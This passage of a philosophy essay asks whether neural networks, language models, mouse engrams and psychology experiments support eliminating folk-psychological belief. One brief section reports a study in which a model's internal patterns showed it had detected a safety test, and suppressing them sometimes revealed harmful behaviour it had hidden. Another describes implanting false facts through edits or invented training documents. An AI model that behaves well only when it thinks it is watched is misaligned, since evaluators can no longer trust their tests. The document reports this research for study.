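to fair: √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.77.

The new sky is much closer to the rainy prototype, so the network classifies it as rainy. A sky that produced (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would be 0.54 from one prototype and 0.47 from the other, so the network could easily misclassify it.

The weights determine where each sky falls in the space and what output the network gives for it. Suppose the weights from the three hidden units to an output unit for rain are 2, −2 and 1. The new sky then gives a total of 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.4, which a standard formula turns into an output of 0.80. If it does rain, the output should have been 1. A simple learning rule changes each weight in proportion to this error and to the activity of the hidden unit it comes from. One step changes the weights to about 2.07, −1.97 and 1.06, and the output for the same sky rises to 0.82.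 But the network uses the same three weights for every sky, so this step also slightly changes its outputs for all the others. For a typical fair sky, the output rises from 0.29 to 0.30.

Paul Churchland often used the example of a network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1988. It classified sonar echoes as coming from either a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, or a rock of similar shape. The network received each of the 208 echoes as 60 numbers, each giving the energy in one frequency band. With twelve hidden units, it correctly classified about 90% of the echoes not used in its training, compared with about 73% with no hidden units. Trained human listeners got between 88% and 97% right, though they may have used information missing from the 60 numbers. Churchland pointed out that training had divided the activation space into a region for mines and a region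 for rocks, with doubtful echoes near the border. Nobody had given the network a rule for telling mines from rocks, and it did not contain one in the form of a sentence.

This is a good model of how someone might recognise a mine, or see at a glance that it is going to rain, but it is less obviously a model of belief. The region for mines is more like a concept than a belief, and a point in that region is at most a momentary judgement that this thing is a mine. But the woman's belief that it would rain lasted all the way to work, even while she was thinking about something else.

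### Comparing one space with another

If beliefs or concepts are positions in a space, two people can share one only if there is some way to compare their spaces. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argued that Churchland had never provided one, an objection they had been making since 1992. A position has meaning only relative to the dimensions of its space, and people's dimensions differ. Suppose you think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension that mine lacks, and the theory provides no way to determine how similar our concepts of Nebraska are.

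They also doubted that similarity would be enough. The laws of folk psychology connect a desire with a belief about the same thing. Someone who wants a diamond and believes the shop sells diamonds will go to the shop. If she believes only that it sells something very similar to diamonds, she may well not go. Churchland could reply that a finer measure of similarity would distinguish the two stones. But he would then need to say which differences matter, and people's answers depend on what they want.

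Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, addressed the first objection with an experiment, which they published in fuller form in 2000. They ignored the dimensions and compared distances. In the sky network, the two prototypes are about 1.00 apart, and the new sky is 0.24 from one and 0.77 from the other. A second network might have only two hidden units and corresponding distances of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. Its units have nothing in common with those of the first network, but the two sets of distances have a correlation of almost exactly 1, so both networks arrange the three skies in the same way.

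Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort measurements of coloured samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the same samples in four codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Networks that used the same code but started from different random weights developed very similar arrangements, with correlations above 0.87. For three of the codes, networks that used different codes also resembled one another, with correlations above 0.8. In a second experiment the number of hidden units ranged from three to ten, and the average correlation among networks with the same code was still 0.93.

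These figures are impressive, but the experimental setup made the networks more likely to be similar. All of them learned to give the same five labels to the same samples, which pushes samples with the same label together whatever the code. Two of the three codes were also almost identical by the same measure before any training. The fourth code, which numbered the samples in order, was the real test of different senses. In the second experiment, networks with that code had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the others. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was probably because they had trained the networks for less time.

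Fodor and Lepore replied that this method compares brain states, not meanings. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties such as being heavy or being alive. They saw no reason to assume that states which match in a neural space also match in a semantic one. This objection seems right, because to compare two networks by this method, someone must already know which sample produced each point. The method therefore relies on a link between points and things in the world without explaining it. But Fodor and Lepore had also claimed that similarity across spaces with different dimensions is undefined, and Laakso and Cottrell did define a useful kind.

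Neuroscientists later adopted much the same method. In *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini recommended it because researchers who want to test a network against a brain rarely know which unit corresponds to which cell. But Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed how such comparisons can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism. They think this may explain some contradictory findings about artificial networks and the vision of monkeys and humans.

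If the method shows that two people's brains organize the world in the same way, and that this organization guides what each person does, then their brain states have something very like content. The Churchlands would then have a case for revising folk psychology but a weaker one for eliminating it.

### Sixteen answers in one set of weights

The best-known argument from networks to eliminativism concerns how networks store information. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) began with three things they thought folk psychology requires of a belief. It must have a meaning, it must help to cause other beliefs and actions, and it must be functionally discrete, meaning that it can come, go or act separately from the person's other beliefs. They called this combination propositional modularity.

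They supported the last requirement with everyday examples. Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but he has forgotten nothing else. Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she goes to her office, where she could do both. According to folk psychology, her wish to see her assistant may be the only one that made her go, even though the other would have been enough. A detective may have two good grounds for thinking that the butler is lying and reach his conclusion from only one of them. In each case, people assume that there is a fact about which state was responsible.

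Ramsey and colleagues then built a network in which they could find no such fact. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They wrote sixteen propositions as strings of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for what it has. For example, "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for each true proposition, such as "fish have gills", and below 0.1 for each false one, such as "cats have fins". Its output was also correct for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

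A network of this size has 68 connection weights and five biases, which are numbers that raise or lower a unit's activity. Together, these 73 numbers store all sixteen answers. Ramsey and colleagues argued that many of these numbers help produce each answer and each number helps produce many answers, and that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur played a part when it judged that cats have paws.

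Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "fish have eggs". The differences between A and B were spread over the whole network, whereas in an older kind of computer model, which stores each proposition as a separate entry, the added entry would be easy to find. Both networks contained the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers could find no other shared feature, described in terms of weights and units, that a scientist could use in a law. They concluded that if human memory works like this, "believes that dogs have fur" doesn't pick out a real kind of state, and beliefs, like phlogiston, don't exist.

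They defended only the conditional claim and did not assert that human memory works like this. They expected that opponents of such networks might welcome their argument as a reason to reject the networks.

### Where a belief might be in Network A

One reply is that each proposition does have its own state, the pattern of activity it produces in the hidden units. "Dogs have fur" always produces the same point in Network A's activation space, and different propositions produce different points. Ramsey and colleagues answered that a network has only one such pattern at a time, whereas people have thousands of beliefs at once. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they haven't thought about it today.

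A better candidate for a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce that pattern when it receives the proposition. A network can have this disposition even when it isn't receiving the proposition, just as sugar is soluble even when dry, and it can have many such dispositions at once. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions are not separate causes. In Network A, whatever disposes the network to respond to one proposition also disposes it to respond to the others, so one disposition can't be active while another is inactive.

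This is not quite true even of Network A. In the code for animals, the third and fourth digits are 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats. An input unit at 0 sends nothing to the hidden layer, so changing the eight connections from those two units would change only the answers about fish. This separation comes from the code, not from learning, and it doesn't isolate the single proposition that fish have gills. But it shows that information can share a network, and even many of its weights, without all of it being used every time. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel made the general point with their own small network, in which one stored representation is active while another in the same connections is not.

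Ramsey and colleagues admitted that Network A might contain an unnoticed system of separate storage, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to find it. This was reasonable in 1990, when researchers had few ways to look for such a system.

Dennett, who replied in 1991, could accept that networks A and B have nothing in common when described by their weights. On his view they still share a real pattern, because someone who knows only that a network has learned that dogs have fur can predict its answer. He also distinguished beliefs from opinions, which he defined as sentences that a person is prepared to put forward as true. Opinions are separate from one another, but only creatures with language have them, and he thought that philosophers had wrongly taken them as the model for all belief.

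This helps with "dogs have fur" but less with Alice. If only one of her wishes made her go to the office, a pattern in her behaviour that fits both wishes equally well doesn't show which one it was. Ramsey and colleagues seem right that people take this question seriously, as when someone wonders whether a friend visited out of affection or to borrow money.

Stich later lost confidence in the last step of the argument. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) he argued that beliefs could exist even if no brain state fits folk psychology's description of them. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets still existed. Whether "belief" refers to something real, as "planet" does, or to nothing, as "phlogiston" does, depends on how words come to refer to things, and he no longer thought that philosophers had a theory of this that could settle the matter.

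### Looking for truth in language models

Dennett and others doubted that networks like A would ever handle more than a few propositions. Language models, very large networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, have since removed that doubt. They answer questions about a huge range of facts, and each fact has to share billions of weights with the others. Researchers can measure every unit and change every weight in these models, so they can look for the separate storage that Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely.

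One method is to train a linear probe. A researcher feeds a model many true and false statements, records the activity in one of its layers, and finds the weighted sum of those activities that best separates the true statements from the false ones. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups found sums that also worked for many new statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that shifting a model's activity across the boundary between the two groups of statements could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This tests whether the model uses the information the probe finds, since researchers can often read information from a network that the network never uses.

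Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that two of the early probes, trained on ordinary statements, did badly when the same statements contained "not". The probes may therefore have detected something that usually goes with truth, such as how often people say a thing, rather than truth itself. Levinstein and Herrmann later proposed four standards for counting a state as a belief: it should be accurate about the world, cohere with the model's other states, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does.

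Studies from 2025 give a mixed picture of how well models meet them. Yuntai Bao and colleagues found that not every model has a consistent boundary between true and false, but that more capable models do better, particularly with negation. Their probes, trained on simple statements, also worked on logically complex ones and on questions. Patrick Haller and colleagues tested four families of model by adding typing errors to statements and rewording them without changing the meaning. The less a statement resembled a model's training text, the less clearly the model's activity separated truth from falsehood, whereas a person still believes that dogs have fur when someone misspells "fur".

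A probe for truth would show only that a model sorts statements into two groups, not that it has a separate state for each statement, which the example of Henry's missing keys requires.

### Changing one fact

Researchers who edit models address that requirement more directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by calculating a small change to the weights in one layer. The edited model also gave the new answer when questions were worded differently, while most of its answers about other things stayed the same. This looks very much like replacing one belief with another.

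Later results made it seem less likely that networks store separate beliefs. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to which layer would be best to edit, so a successful edit does not show where the fact was stored. The same year, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often failed to change related answers. For example, a model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also say that a visitor has to travel to Italy to climb it. A person who came to believe the tower was in Rome would normally accept that too.

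In 2025 Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models hold such implanted facts by checking whether a model used the new fact in problems several steps removed from it, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether probes classified the fact like one the model had learned normally. Direct edits to the weights did poorly. Training the model on many invented documents in which the fact was assumed to be true often did well, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

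The method that changes the fewest weights gives the least belief-like result, but this doesn't prove Ramsey and colleagues right, because folk psychology never required beliefs to be isolated. They pointed out that nobody could believe that the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about keys and refrigerators, and that one new belief often leads to others. The edited model's new fact is too separate from its other knowledge. Training on documents produces something closer to what people ordinarily mean by a belief, a state that someone can add without retraining everything and that then affects whatever it is relevant to.

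### Words that a model is ready to use

None of these studies shows which of a model's states are at work on a given occasion, which was the question about Alice. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) offer some evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to use a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they worked out how a small change in activity would affect the model's later output, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. The averaging was meant to pick out words the model is ready to use in general, not just words it is about to produce.

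Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at any moment. When the team asked the Claude model Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. As it did so, patterns for "thoughts" and "consciousness" became active, as did patterns for "halfway" and "done", although neither of those last two words appeared in the request or the answer. When the researchers suppressed the whole set of patterns, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, patterns for "fake" and "fictional" showed that the model had detected the test, and removing those patterns sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that it had not shown before.

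These patterns have most of the properties that Ramsey and colleagues said no such network would have: they are meaningful, fairly distinct, and causally active on some occasions and not on others. Dehaene and Naccache, who support the brain theory that inspired the finding, discussed it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and their questions led to some changes in the report of the finding before publication. The evidence still comes mainly from a company studying its own models, and the method misses many ideas that take more than one word to express.

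The method's output is also a list of words rather than a proposition. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition could be something the system takes to be true, aims at or merely supposes. The words "fake" and "fictional" are easy enough to interpret in a test, but a friend who knew only that "rain" and "umbrella" were active in the woman's brain would not know whether she expected rain or had just remembered that the forecast was dry.

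Chalmers also distinguishes lasting beliefs from passing judgements. He suggests that in a network, the judgements are patterns of activity and the beliefs are in the weights. Ramsey and colleagues' objection to identifying beliefs with patterns of activity therefore still applies to the patterns Gurnee and colleagues found. Those patterns could be what happens when a belief is used, but the belief itself would have to be in the weights, where the editing studies have found it much harder to separate one fact from another.

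### A false memory in a mouse

In an animal, a lasting change that stores a particular memory is called an engram. Neuroscientists can now label some of the cells involved and switch them on with light. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues used this technique to give mice a memory of something that had not happened. The experiment had three main steps:

- A mouse explored a harmless box, A. Cells that were active in its dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only a few per cent of cells respond to any one place, began to make a protein that is sensitive to light. A drug in the mouse's food then prevented any more cells from doing so.
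- The next day the mouse received mild shocks to its feet in a different box, B. At the same time, light from a fibre in its brain switched on the cells labelled in A.
- The researchers put the mouse back in A, where it had never received a shock, and measured how long it froze, which is what frightened mice do.

The mice froze more in A than did control mice whose labelled cells did not respond to light. They froze no more than the controls in a third box, so the shocks had not simply made them nervous everywhere. Given a choice, they also avoided the part of an apparatus that resembled A. The labelled cells evidently carried information specific to A, which affected both where the mice froze and where they chose to go.

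Ramirez and colleagues also tried labelling cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, and got no false memory. The sets of CA1 cells that respond to different boxes overlap much more. So memories of two places may be fairly separate in one part of the brain and much more mixed in another nearby.

Overlap doesn't always prevent one memory from acting alone. In 2018 Kareem Abdou and colleagues taught mice to fear two different tones. The two memories shared many cells in the amygdala, which is important for fear. When the researchers used light to weaken the connections specific to one tone, the mice lost their fear of that tone but still feared the other. This is quite close to what happened to Henry. The cells were shared, as the hidden units are in Network A, but the memories depended on separate connections.

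Other results show that an engram is little like a separate, fixed record. Yaniv Ziv and colleagues recorded from CA1 for weeks in mice that kept returning to the same place. Only about 15 to 25% of the cells active on one day were active on another, though those cells kept their preferred positions. In 2025 Marco Uytiepo and colleagues used electron microscopes to reconstruct connections between cells that had been active together during learning. They found no strong tendency for these cells to connect with one another, though one would be expected if a memory were a closed group of cells.

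A mouse's fear of a box is also much simpler than the belief that it will rain. The experiment doesn't show whether the mouse believes that shocks happen in box A or merely fears the box. To show that it has the belief, researchers would need to find the mouse combining this information with something else it had learned, as the woman combined the forecast with what she knew about umbrellas.

### From networks and mice to people

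Ramsey and colleagues' argument applies to people only if human memory resembles Network A, and in one respect it plainly doesn't. If someone tells Henry once that the keys are in the refrigerator, he will remember it without being retrained on the rest of what he knows. This is hard to achieve in networks trained in the usual way. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to add one to various numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second task, it lost the ability to do the first almost at once.

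In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested that brains avoid this problem by having two kinds of memory. The hippocampus quickly stores particular events in patterns that overlap little, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly builds general knowledge in connections that many facts share. If they are right, folk psychology uses the word "belief" for two rather different things. The woman's belief that it will rain today, from this morning's forecast, may depend at first on a fairly separate trace. Her belief that umbrellas keep people dry may be as spread out as Network A's information about dogs. Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion would then have some force for the second belief and much less for the first.

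Finding separate beliefs in a language model can't show that people have them, because a model and a brain could easily store the same facts in different ways. It can refute the general claim that a network which spreads its information over shared weights can't contain separate, meaningful and active states. Gurnee and colleagues' results already count against that claim for temporary states, and better model editing might do the same for lasting ones. A failure to find separate beliefs in a model has even less bearing on people. If a model loses its grasp of a fact when a word is misspelled, that may be because it learned only from text, whereas the woman has also learned from getting wet.

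When the friend says that she took the umbrella because she believed it would rain, he implies that she would probably have left it at home if she had not believed this and all else had been much the same. That could be true even if the belief were not separate enough for a surgeon to find or cut out. It would be false if her expectation of rain could not change without also changing many of her other beliefs at random, as would happen in a brain entirely like Network A. But when people learn that the forecast has changed, they leave their umbrellas behind without forgetting what umbrellas are for.

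## Whether the sciences of the mind are giving up everyday mental terms

In 1981 Paul Churchland expected scientists to eventually stop explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. In the 45 years since then, psychologists and neuroscientists have found that folk psychology gets a good deal wrong. But whether their findings support him depends on how wrong people can be about something before we should conclude that it doesn't exist.

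### How wrong people can be about something real

Stephen Stich did much to spread the idea that there might be no beliefs, in his 1983 book and in a paper on networks with Ramsey and Garon. By 1991 he no longer trusted the arguments for it. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he pointed out that folk psychology could make many false claims about beliefs even if beliefs exist. An eliminativist needs a further premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* states as "The posits of false theories do not exist." This premise is too strong, since ancient astronomers were badly wrong about stars that did exist. Stich added that every current theory probably contains some errors, so by this standard nothing that scientists now believe in would exist.

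Eliminativists had usually relied on a more careful premise, the description theory of reference, on which a scientific term names whatever fits most of the claims made about it in its scientific theory. If nothing fits most of the claims folk psychology makes about beliefs, then "belief" names nothing. William Lycan preferred the causal-historical theory, on which a word names whatever people were in contact with when they introduced it, however badly they described it. This explains how ancient astronomers could talk about stars, since they were looking at them. Lycan expected "belief" to name some inner state that carries information, even if that state has few of the features that common sense attributes to it.

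The causal-historical theory may count too many terms as referring to something. The chemists who introduced "phlogiston" were in contact with something whenever they watched a candle go out in a closed jar. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, objects that the theory may make "phlogiston" name air without oxygen and "spirit possession" name a psychological disturbance. Stich had once made a similar objection to Lycan and concluded that the right account must lie somewhere between the two theories. In 1991 he decided that there is no right account for cases like these.

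Stich's reason was that philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions. Most people say, for example, that "Jonah" would still name a real man even if the story about him and the great fish was made up. Stich thought that these intuitions come from a folk theory of reference, which may give no answer in unusual cases. He suggested taking a theory you accept, imagining that scientists reject its claims one by one, and asking at each step whether its main term still names anything. He reported that most people eventually have no clear opinion. If so, and if folk psychology is as bad as eliminativists think, "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. Stich admitted that he didn't have the data to prove this, and people do have a clear opinion that "phlogiston" names nothing.

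Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, gave a different objection, which doesn't depend on people lacking clear intuitions. Suppose a theory of reference implies that "phlogiston" names air without oxygen. Something is phlogiston if and only if "phlogiston" names it, so it seems to follow that phlogiston exists. Most people would conclude that the theory describes the wrong relation between words and things. But then they are using their opinion about phlogiston to judge the theory, and can't also use the theory to settle whether phlogiston exists. Bishop and Stich found this problem in both the eliminativists' argument and Lycan's argument for beliefs.

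Stich is less hostile to folk psychology in his later work. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Stich and His Critics*, his models of how people understand one another contain "belief boxes" and "desire boxes". Egan (2009) thinks Stich was right to give up eliminativism but isn't convinced that he did so for the right reasons.

Papineau proposes a more useful test. He divides the claims people make with a term into those that are definitely part of its definition, those that definitely aren't, and those whose status nobody has settled. For example, suppose that atoms are by definition the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that they combine in simple ratios. Nobody has settled whether having a nucleus is also part of the definition, but this doesn't matter because the same things fit the definition either way.

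An imprecise definition might matter in the case of belief. Suppose a belief must by definition carry information about how things are and help to guide action, but nobody has settled whether it must also be a separate inner cause. If people have states that do both but are not separate inner causes, then whether they have beliefs has no factual answer until someone tightens the definition. Papineau agrees with Stich that the question is indeterminate in this way.

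Lycan reaches a similar conclusion from a more confident starting point. He borrows a method from the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who answered arguments against material objects by saying he was more certain of having hands than of any philosopher's premises. Lycan is likewise more certain that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa than he is of any argument that she has no beliefs. He grants that science can overturn common sense. But he says an argument from neuroscience to eliminativism also needs a philosophical premise about what having a belief requires, and that this premise will always be less certain than the fact about Granny.

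That depends on how much the claim about Granny implies. Lycan compares belief with the solidity of a granite boulder. Physicists discovered that the boulder is mostly empty space, so it isn't solid in the sense of being filled all the way through, though it is still hard and has no visible gaps, which is a more modest sense of "solid". He allows that scientists might one day have to distinguish a modest sense of "believe" from a more demanding one similarly. A discovery would then support elimination only if it showed that people don't have beliefs even in the modest sense.

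### What people know about their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often don't know why they chose something, though most assume they do. In one study, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

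Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They proposed that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. This is close to Churchland's view that people introspect by applying a learned theory to themselves.

*Telling Just What We Know (2025)* argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they are unclear about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know which pair she thought best without knowing that its position made her think so. The study also put participants in a difficult position, since the stockings were identical and there was no good reason for their choice that they could report.

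In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they are explaining a choice they never made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, or at most 26% if we count everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. One man explained that he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

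Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues then compared the explanations people gave for real choices with those they gave after a swap, and found very few differences. This is a reason to suspect that people sometimes invent their reasons for real choices too, but it isn't proof, because an accurate explanation can sound just like an invented one.

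The effect has appeared with other choices. In 2010 Hall's group offered supermarket shoppers samples of jam and tea, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In 2013 it secretly altered people's answers to a political survey, and they corrected no more than 22% of the altered answers. But the size of the effect depends on the circumstances. Also in 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but a trained interviewer helped people recall the moment of choosing before they gave their reasons. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

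People may also be better at reporting how they made choices that depend on several known features. In 2025 Adam Morris and colleagues asked participants how much weight they had given to each feature of the options, and compared the answers with weights estimated from their choices. The reports were fairly accurate.

All this is evidence that people can be wrong about their own minds, but it is much weaker evidence that they have no beliefs or preferences. The natural way to describe a swap is that a man preferred one face, lost track of this, and then sincerely explained why he preferred the other. An eliminativist can reply that he only pointed at one photograph and then talked about another, but that doesn't explain why he pointed at the first. Similarly, if the woman says she took her umbrella because of the forecast when she really took it out of habit, her explanation is wrong, but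 it doesn't follow that she had no belief about the weather.

### How much intentions change what people do

People predict one another's behaviour partly from intentions, so it would count against folk psychology if intentions made no difference to what people do. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which researchers had randomly assigned some people to a programme that strengthened an intention, for example to exercise more. On average the programmes raised intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation and the corresponding behaviour by 0.36, which put the average participant above about 75% of the control group in intention and about 64% in behaviour.

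Webb and Sheeran concluded that intentions do affect behaviour, but considerably less than surveys had suggested. The difference may be smaller than it seems. If the programmes changed behaviour only by changing intentions, then raising an intention by one standard deviation raises the behaviour by 0.36/0.66, or about 0.55 standard deviations. That is close to the average correlation of about 0.53 in earlier studies, which asked people what they intended and later checked what they had done. The programmes changed behaviour only modestly partly because they changed intentions only moderately.

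Churchland's law about desire and action allowed for exceptions such as conflicting desires, but it didn't say how often they arise. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions matter less when people have little control over the outcome or have formed a habit. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran reported that people who intend to reach a goal are more likely to succeed if they decide in advance when and where to act, such as going to the gym on Monday straight after work. Across 94 tests, such plans raised success by about 0.65 of a standard deviation. The researchers made this progress in explaining behaviour using the concepts of goal and intention.

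### A language model that predicts choices

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues reported a very different way of predicting people. They further trained Llama, Meta's language model, on the results of 160 psychology experiments, which they had rewritten in ordinary English. The data covered more than 60,000 people and ten million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted a person's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the person's choices so far.

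Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data it had not been trained on. They measured log loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person did. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for psychologists' models of the same tasks. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, and the psychologists' models gave about 57% (e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64 and e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57). Centaur outperformed these models in nearly every experiment. It also did well when the team changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

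Critics doubt that we can learn much about the mind from Centaur. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which people typically recall about seven digits, and it recalled up to 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for a task with an order to choose a particular option, and Centaur often kept giving the answers people had given under the original instructions. It may have learned patterns in the sequences of answers without using the instructions as a person would. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues let Centaur make whole series of choices by itself, and these differed systematically from people's.

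Centaur predicts behavior, but it isn't yet a rival to folk psychology. A rival would have to describe what goes on in people in place of believing and wanting. Nobody has extracted such a description from Centaur's weights, and even its input is text about what someone was told and did. Still, its success weakens one argument for the existence of beliefs. Jerry Fodor inferred that folk psychology is roughly true from how well people predict one another. Centaur often predicts choices better than psychologists' models do, but nobody infers from this that human brains run Llama, the language model Centaur is built on.

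Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model produced the rule that people pick the product with more favourable ratings and consult the better experts only to break a tie. The team then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule didn't, and found that people had often followed a reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both the number of favourable ratings and the experts' reliability predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The improved theory still describes people as taking advice and giving more weight to sources they have reason to trust.

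### Keeping "fear" for the feeling

Neuroscientists have changed the vocabulary of emotion more deliberately. Joseph LeDoux became known for tracing how a rat learns to freeze at a tone that has come before a shock. This learning depends on the amygdala, which many scientists and journalists came to call the brain's fear centre. In 2014 LeDoux argued that this name was a mistake he had helped to spread. He proposed keeping "fear" for the conscious feeling and saying that the rat's circuits detect and respond to threats.

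His reason was that each can occur without the other. When an experimenter flashes a threatening picture too briefly for people to see it, their bodies may react although they report no fear. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues studied three patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, one of whom was known for showing no fear of snakes or spiders. When the patients breathed air with a high level of carbon dioxide, all three panicked.

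Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington objected that LeDoux's proposal would discourage psychiatrists from learning about fear from animals, and that the same system could produce both the feeling and the behaviour. Whoever is right, LeDoux wants to keep the word "fear" but restrict it to roughly what most people already mean by it. He wants to remove the concept that scientists had stretched to cover a circuit.

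Paul Griffiths would make a larger change and drop "emotion" as a scientific category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he divides emotions into three groups. Some, such as basic fear and anger, are quick automatic reactions that evolved. Others, such as jealousy and shame, depend more on thought and upbringing. The third group consists of social constructions. Griffiths argues that the mechanisms behind these groups are too different for a single category to be useful. Critics reply that the same standard would also remove "memory" and "inference", which psychologists can hardly do without.

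Russell Poldrack has asked whether brain scans support psychologists' categories at all. In 2006 he examined a common inference, from activity in a region to the mental process a person must have been using. In a database of brain scans, Broca's area, which is associated with speech, was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8.5% of those that didn't. If language was as likely as not beforehand, seeing the area active raises its probability to

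0.19/(0.19 + 0.085) ≈ 0.69.

This is weak evidence, and it shows that a single region doesn't correspond neatly to an everyday or even a scientific category.

Elizabeth Beam, Poldrack and colleagues tried to find better categories in 2021. They used a computer to group words for mental functions with the brain regions that appeared alongside them in nearly 20,000 articles. In articles they had set aside for testing, these links between words and regions held up better than links based on two frameworks designed by experts. The words came from the articles, though, so the method could regroup psychologists' vocabulary but not replace it.

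In 2025 Shaun Quah and colleagues used 84 maps of brain activity, from 19 studies with 6,192 participants, to test the Research Domain Criteria, a framework that the US National Institute of Mental Health introduced to organise research on mental disorders. The framework fitted the maps better when the researchers added a domain common to all the tasks and split the category of cognitive systems. They recommended revising the framework.

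Everyday descriptions sometimes predict how people live better than scientific tests do. In 2019 Ian Eisenberg, Poldrack and colleagues gave 522 people a large set of laboratory tasks and questionnaires meant to measure self-control and related traits. Results from the tasks were only weakly related to results from the questionnaires. The questionnaires, in which people described themselves, modestly predicted outcomes such as drinking and finances, while the tasks mostly failed to. The term "self-control" may therefore describe a person fairly well even if it doesn't correspond to a single mechanism in the brain.

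### Where scientists still use belief and value

Neuroscientists who study decisions often assume that people combine something like a belief with something like a desire. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, and that getting wet would be five times as bad as carrying an umbrella. If the badness of carrying it is 1, the expected badness of leaving it at home is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so she should take it. This calculation is more exact than her friend's explanation, but it still combines a belief with a desire.

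Some evidence suggests that brains contain quantities like these. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded brain cells behind the eyes of monkeys that were choosing between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey was indifferent between one drop of the first juice and three of the second, many cells responded equally to the two offers, whichever side each was on. In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa's group found that a weak electric current in the same area biased monkeys' choices in a predictable direction.

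Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that such results don't show that the brain computes value. An animal could learn what to do in each situation, or compare two offers directly, without putting them on a common scale. This is the closest decision research has come to an eliminativist dispute. If they are right, at least some choices can be explained without value, a scientific descendant of desire. But a monkey that reliably works for grape juice and turns down water would still want the juice in the modest sense.

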